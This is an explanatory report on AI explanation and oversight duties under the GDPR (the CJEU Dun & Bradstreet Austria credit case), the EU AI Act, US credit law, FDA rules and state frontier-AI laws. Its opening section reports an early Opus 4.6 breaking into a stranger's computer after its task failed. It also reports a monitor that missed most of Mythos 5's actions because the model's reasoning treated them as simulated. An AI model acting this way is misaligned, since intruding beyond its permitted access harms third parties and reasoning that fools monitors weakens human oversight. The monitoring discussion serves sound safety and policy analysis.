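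Operators who use one AI model to monitor another need to decide what the monitor reads. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50%. METR had a similar problem in the OpenAI investigation. The AI models it used for analysis often accepted the agents' reasoning, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called these models "very credulous".

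Removing the chain of thought from what a monitor reads can make it miss harm. In the research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

Agents also need a way to give up. When Anthropic's researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun that began from the point where its target had disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up and tried to use it after making its own task impossible, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other routes and broke into a stranger's computer. Operators can check that the command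 works before giving an agent any task.

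## What the law requires to be explained

Anthropic could examine its own models however it liked, but a person refused credit by an automated system usually depends on the law to get any explanation. Operators and auditors who did not build a system may also depend on the law.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, identified in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her how the assessment worked. The agency objected that the information was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

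An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency had to give her the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court asked the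 Court of Justice how much of this the agency had to disclose under European law, and what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually state their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

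Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone company had refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that, under a 2023 Court of Justice ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

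### What the court required

The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which data the agency used and how. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

An agency that sent her only the formula, or a detailed description of every step, would still break the law, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. They also compared translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch, relevance in Romanian and importance in Polish, and the court decided that the information should have all these qualities.

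The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" matters as much as the requirement to be clear. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it had to explain the difference. A plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough. A post hoc explanation from a method such as LIME might also be inadequate if it did not match what the model had done with her data.

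The court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an explanation of how much her result would have changed if her data had been different. The agency could work this out with a counterfactual test.

The court held that an agency that considers some of the information a protected trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because the law normally denied people access whenever this would reveal a trade secret. The court did not adopt the expert's view that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself, and it left the outcome of her case to the court in Vienna.

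### An explanation that keeps the mechanism secret

Suppose an agency gives an applicant a score of 480, and a phone company accepts only customers with 500 or more. The agency tells her that it used her age, the time she had lived at her address and a record of one unpaid bill. It then reruns the same model, changing one item at a time, and sends her the results. (The figures are invented.)

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
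|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | Refused |
| No unpaid bill | 540 | Accepted |
| Three years at her address instead of one | 505 | Accepted |
| Ten years older | 485 | Refused |

This would probably satisfy the judgment if it included a sentence or two on how the agency uses these data to predict whether people pay. The applicant can see that the unpaid bill mattered most. If it belonged to a previous tenant, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. If it was hers, she can still argue that one unpaid bill is a poor reason to refuse a €10 contract.

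She would learn very little about how the score is calculated. One model consistent with the table adds 60 points for having no unpaid bill and 25 for the longer residence, so making both changes would give her a score of 565. Another adds only the larger of the two amounts, which would give her 540. A neural network that nobody can interpret could also produce the same table.

An agency could also mislead her without writing anything false. If it used her postcode but left that out of the letter, she would not know to ask about it. If it published too many such results, competitors might copy the model or applicants might game it, as the lender in Tomsett and colleagues' example feared. The data protection authority is better placed than the applicant in both cases, because the GDPR gives it the power to obtain all the information it needs. It could ask for the full list of inputs and have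 the agency repeat the reruns.

### What operators and overseers must understand

The GDPR right helps people who have already received a decision. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also covers the people who run a system. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These are used for purposes listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, or are part of products covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act calls developers "providers" and operators "deployers".

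Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 of the EU AI Act determine who has to understand what.

| Article | Who must understand | What they must understand |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The operator | What the output means, how accurate the system is, and when it may become unsafe |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system | Its relevant capacities and limitations, how to interpret its output, and when to override or stop it |
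| 26 | The operator | Whether the system is creating a risk in use |
| 86 | The person affected | The system's part in a decision and the main elements of that decision |

None of these articles requires anyone to know a system's internal mechanism, though Article 13 comes closest. It requires developers to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system lacks this ability could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

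Developers can also include in the instructions only what they know. The pneumonia model's developers knew that all their data came from hospital patients, and they would have had to tell a hospital that this limited the model's use. But if they had built only the neural network and never noticed the asthma rule, they could not have warned about it.

Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, although the clinicians in Jabbour's study followed biased models even when heat maps pointed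 to the fault.

Seth and Sankarapu criticise the requirement that overseers can "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act does not say how faithful an interpretation must be to the model or how to check this. They argue that, on a permissive reading, a developer could comply by supplying saliency maps. That reading would allow even the maps that barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

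Under Article 26, operators must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If an operator has reason to think a system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months may be too short for some investigations, since Anthropic found one of its January incidents only in August.

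### Who can demand an explanation under Article 86

The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many of those cases, because it applies when an operator makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. An explanatory note in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers more narrowly to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so courts may have to decide how much influence the system must have had.

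Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so an applicant in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 also differs from the GDPR in content, since it refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision but not the system's logic. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition of an explanation also applies to the AI Act. If courts agree, a bank would have to explain how the model used an applicant's data as well as what the employee decided. The duty falls on the bank, so if it bought the model from someone else, it would need the developer's help or at least the ability to rerun the model.

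Article 86 covers few of the systems whose failure can kill people. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and it excludes one of the eight areas on that list: safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). If the power-grid agent in Shah and colleagues' example burned out a line, the people who lost electricity could not use Article 86 to find out why. The exclusion may change little in practice, because an agent that controls a grid seldom makes decisions about particular people.

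Aircraft, cars and medical devices come under product safety laws, which Article 86 does not mention. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would have to rely on accident investigators or a lawsuit for an explanation. An AI prescriber like Nolla's would probably count as a medical device in Europe. A patient it refused might still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if no doctor took part in the decision.

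The main exception is emergency care, where the annex lists systems that prioritise calls or sort patients by urgency. If a hospital used the pneumonia model to sort patients in its emergency department, a patient with asthma who was sent home could ask for the main elements of that decision. To answer honestly, the hospital would have to say that asthma had lowered the estimated risk. That might alarm the patient's own doctor, but the patient would already be at home.

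### Dates, standards and older systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the listed uses. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays the sections of the Act that define and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027, so a person who invoked Article 86 before then might well fail.

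If a developer puts a credit model on the market before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it until someone significantly changes its design. The developer can go on selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. This exemption gives developers a reason not to improve old models, and may lead to disputes over whether retraining a model changes its design.

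The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its developer intended it to prevent or reduce danger, so a feature meant purely for convenience does not have one. But the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people. A learned version of MCAS would qualify on that ground even if its developer had added it only to make an aircraft handle like an older one. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, though. Authorities only have to take them into account when they write aviation rules, and machinery is moving to a similar arrangement.

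Another amendment weakened a duty that covers all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to help staff develop that knowledge, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 is stricter and requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

Harmonised European standards are supposed to define what counts as proof of compliance, and authorities presume that developers who follow them have met the corresponding requirements. But the standards are late, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement. The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to the arrival of the standards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that legislators instead chose fixed dates, which will apply whether or not the standards are ready. A hospital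 supplier might then have to show that doctors can correctly interpret its model's output, even though there is no agreed way to measure this.

The supplier could still test whether doctors understand the output by giving them a set of cases that includes some of the model's known errors, as Jabbour did, and counting how often they notice. Describing the heat map in the manual would show only that the supplier had told doctors about it.

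### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Act, lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. They must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan.

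The official commentary on the regulation describes one way for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant with people who scored just high enough to be accepted, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below their average. Suppose those people averaged 70 points for payment history and the applicant got 10, while they averaged 40 for time at their address and the applicant got 15. The gaps are 60 and 25, so the lender would list payment history first.

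This method suits a model that adds up points. With a neural network, the lender has to use a post hoc method to divide the score among the factors, and different methods may produce different reasons. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that three years would have been acceptable. The American notice is therefore easier to produce than the explanation the Court of Justice suggested, but less useful to someone who wants to know what would have changed the result.

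In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Such guidance has no legal force, and the bureau has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies to lenders with or without the circular.

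### Transparency for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration has focused on what clinicians and patients need to know to use a device safely. In 2024 it published non-binding transparency principles with the British and Canadian regulators. The principles encourage developers to communicate a device's purpose, development and performance, and its logic "when available". That wording allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

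Congress has exempted software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that cites a guideline and lists the patient's relevant test results might qualify. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so adding a heat map to an X-ray model would not exempt it.

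This gives developers a practical reason to build systems that clinicians can check. But it assumes that a clinician who can review the reasons will do so, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did not seem to check them closely.

### Disclosure and audits for frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to prevent disasters involving the most capable AI models, but these laws do not give individuals a right to have decisions explained. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that since January 2026, California's law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law also takes effect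 in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

The public will therefore learn what a developer plans to do about certain risks, and the state will learn that something has gone wrong, but neither will necessarily learn why. Anthropic took almost two months to withdraw its first explanation of the 2026 attacks. A developer that had to report within 72 hours could describe what its agent had done, but any cause it gave would be a guess. Regulators would learn more if developers also had to correct their first reports as an investigation went on. Corrections matter even when a company knows what happened, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its first reports.

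Seth and Sankarapu compare SB 53 with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required outside parties to assess a developer's safety measures. They argue that SB 53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but replaced outside checks with disclosure. A reader of a published framework can see that a company promises to test for dangerous behaviour, but not how good the tests are.

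Illinois goes further, but the value of an audit depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who sees only documents can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, but cannot search the model for a concealed objective. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven AI laws and policies from around the world and found that none of them normally gives outside evaluators the access they would need to verify every claim. They rate Singapore's voluntary testing scheme highest because it breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions.

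### Paperwork and the chance to object

Companies can meet many of these duties by producing documents that nobody uses. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting satisfied Vienna's city council, although it told CK almost nothing. Seth and Sankarapu think such shortcuts will probably persist because developers want to release products quickly, governments want their own industries to compete, and surface tests are easier to run than deeper ones. They also expect that once regulators accept weak evidence under one law, lawmakers will accept it under the next.

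Defenders of explanation duties reply that even a short explanation lets people challenge a decision. BEUC argues that without one, consumers cannot detect errors or discrimination, and it wants EU guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and compensation. CK's case supports this. The agency's answer was poor, but it contained a score that contradicted the refusal, which the court in Vienna took as a sign that the answer was false. If the agency had been free to say nothing, the judges would have had no score to compare with the refusal.

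Her case also shows how slowly this protection can work. More than five years passed between the first ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would go to court for that long over a €10 phone contract, so an agency could give many customers empty explanations before anyone challenged it.

The defence is strongest for credit, jobs and benefits, where the person affected knows about the decision, can often spot a mistake in their own data, and may still get a new decision. It is much weaker where the harm is physical and sudden. The woman beneath the Cruise robotaxi could not contest its decision to pull over, and the passengers on the two 737 MAX flights did not know there was a decision to contest. In such cases, somebody has to examine the system for them before it is used. Under the AI Act, national authorities will do part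 of that work, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several EU countries had not yet appointed theirs in the summer of 2026.
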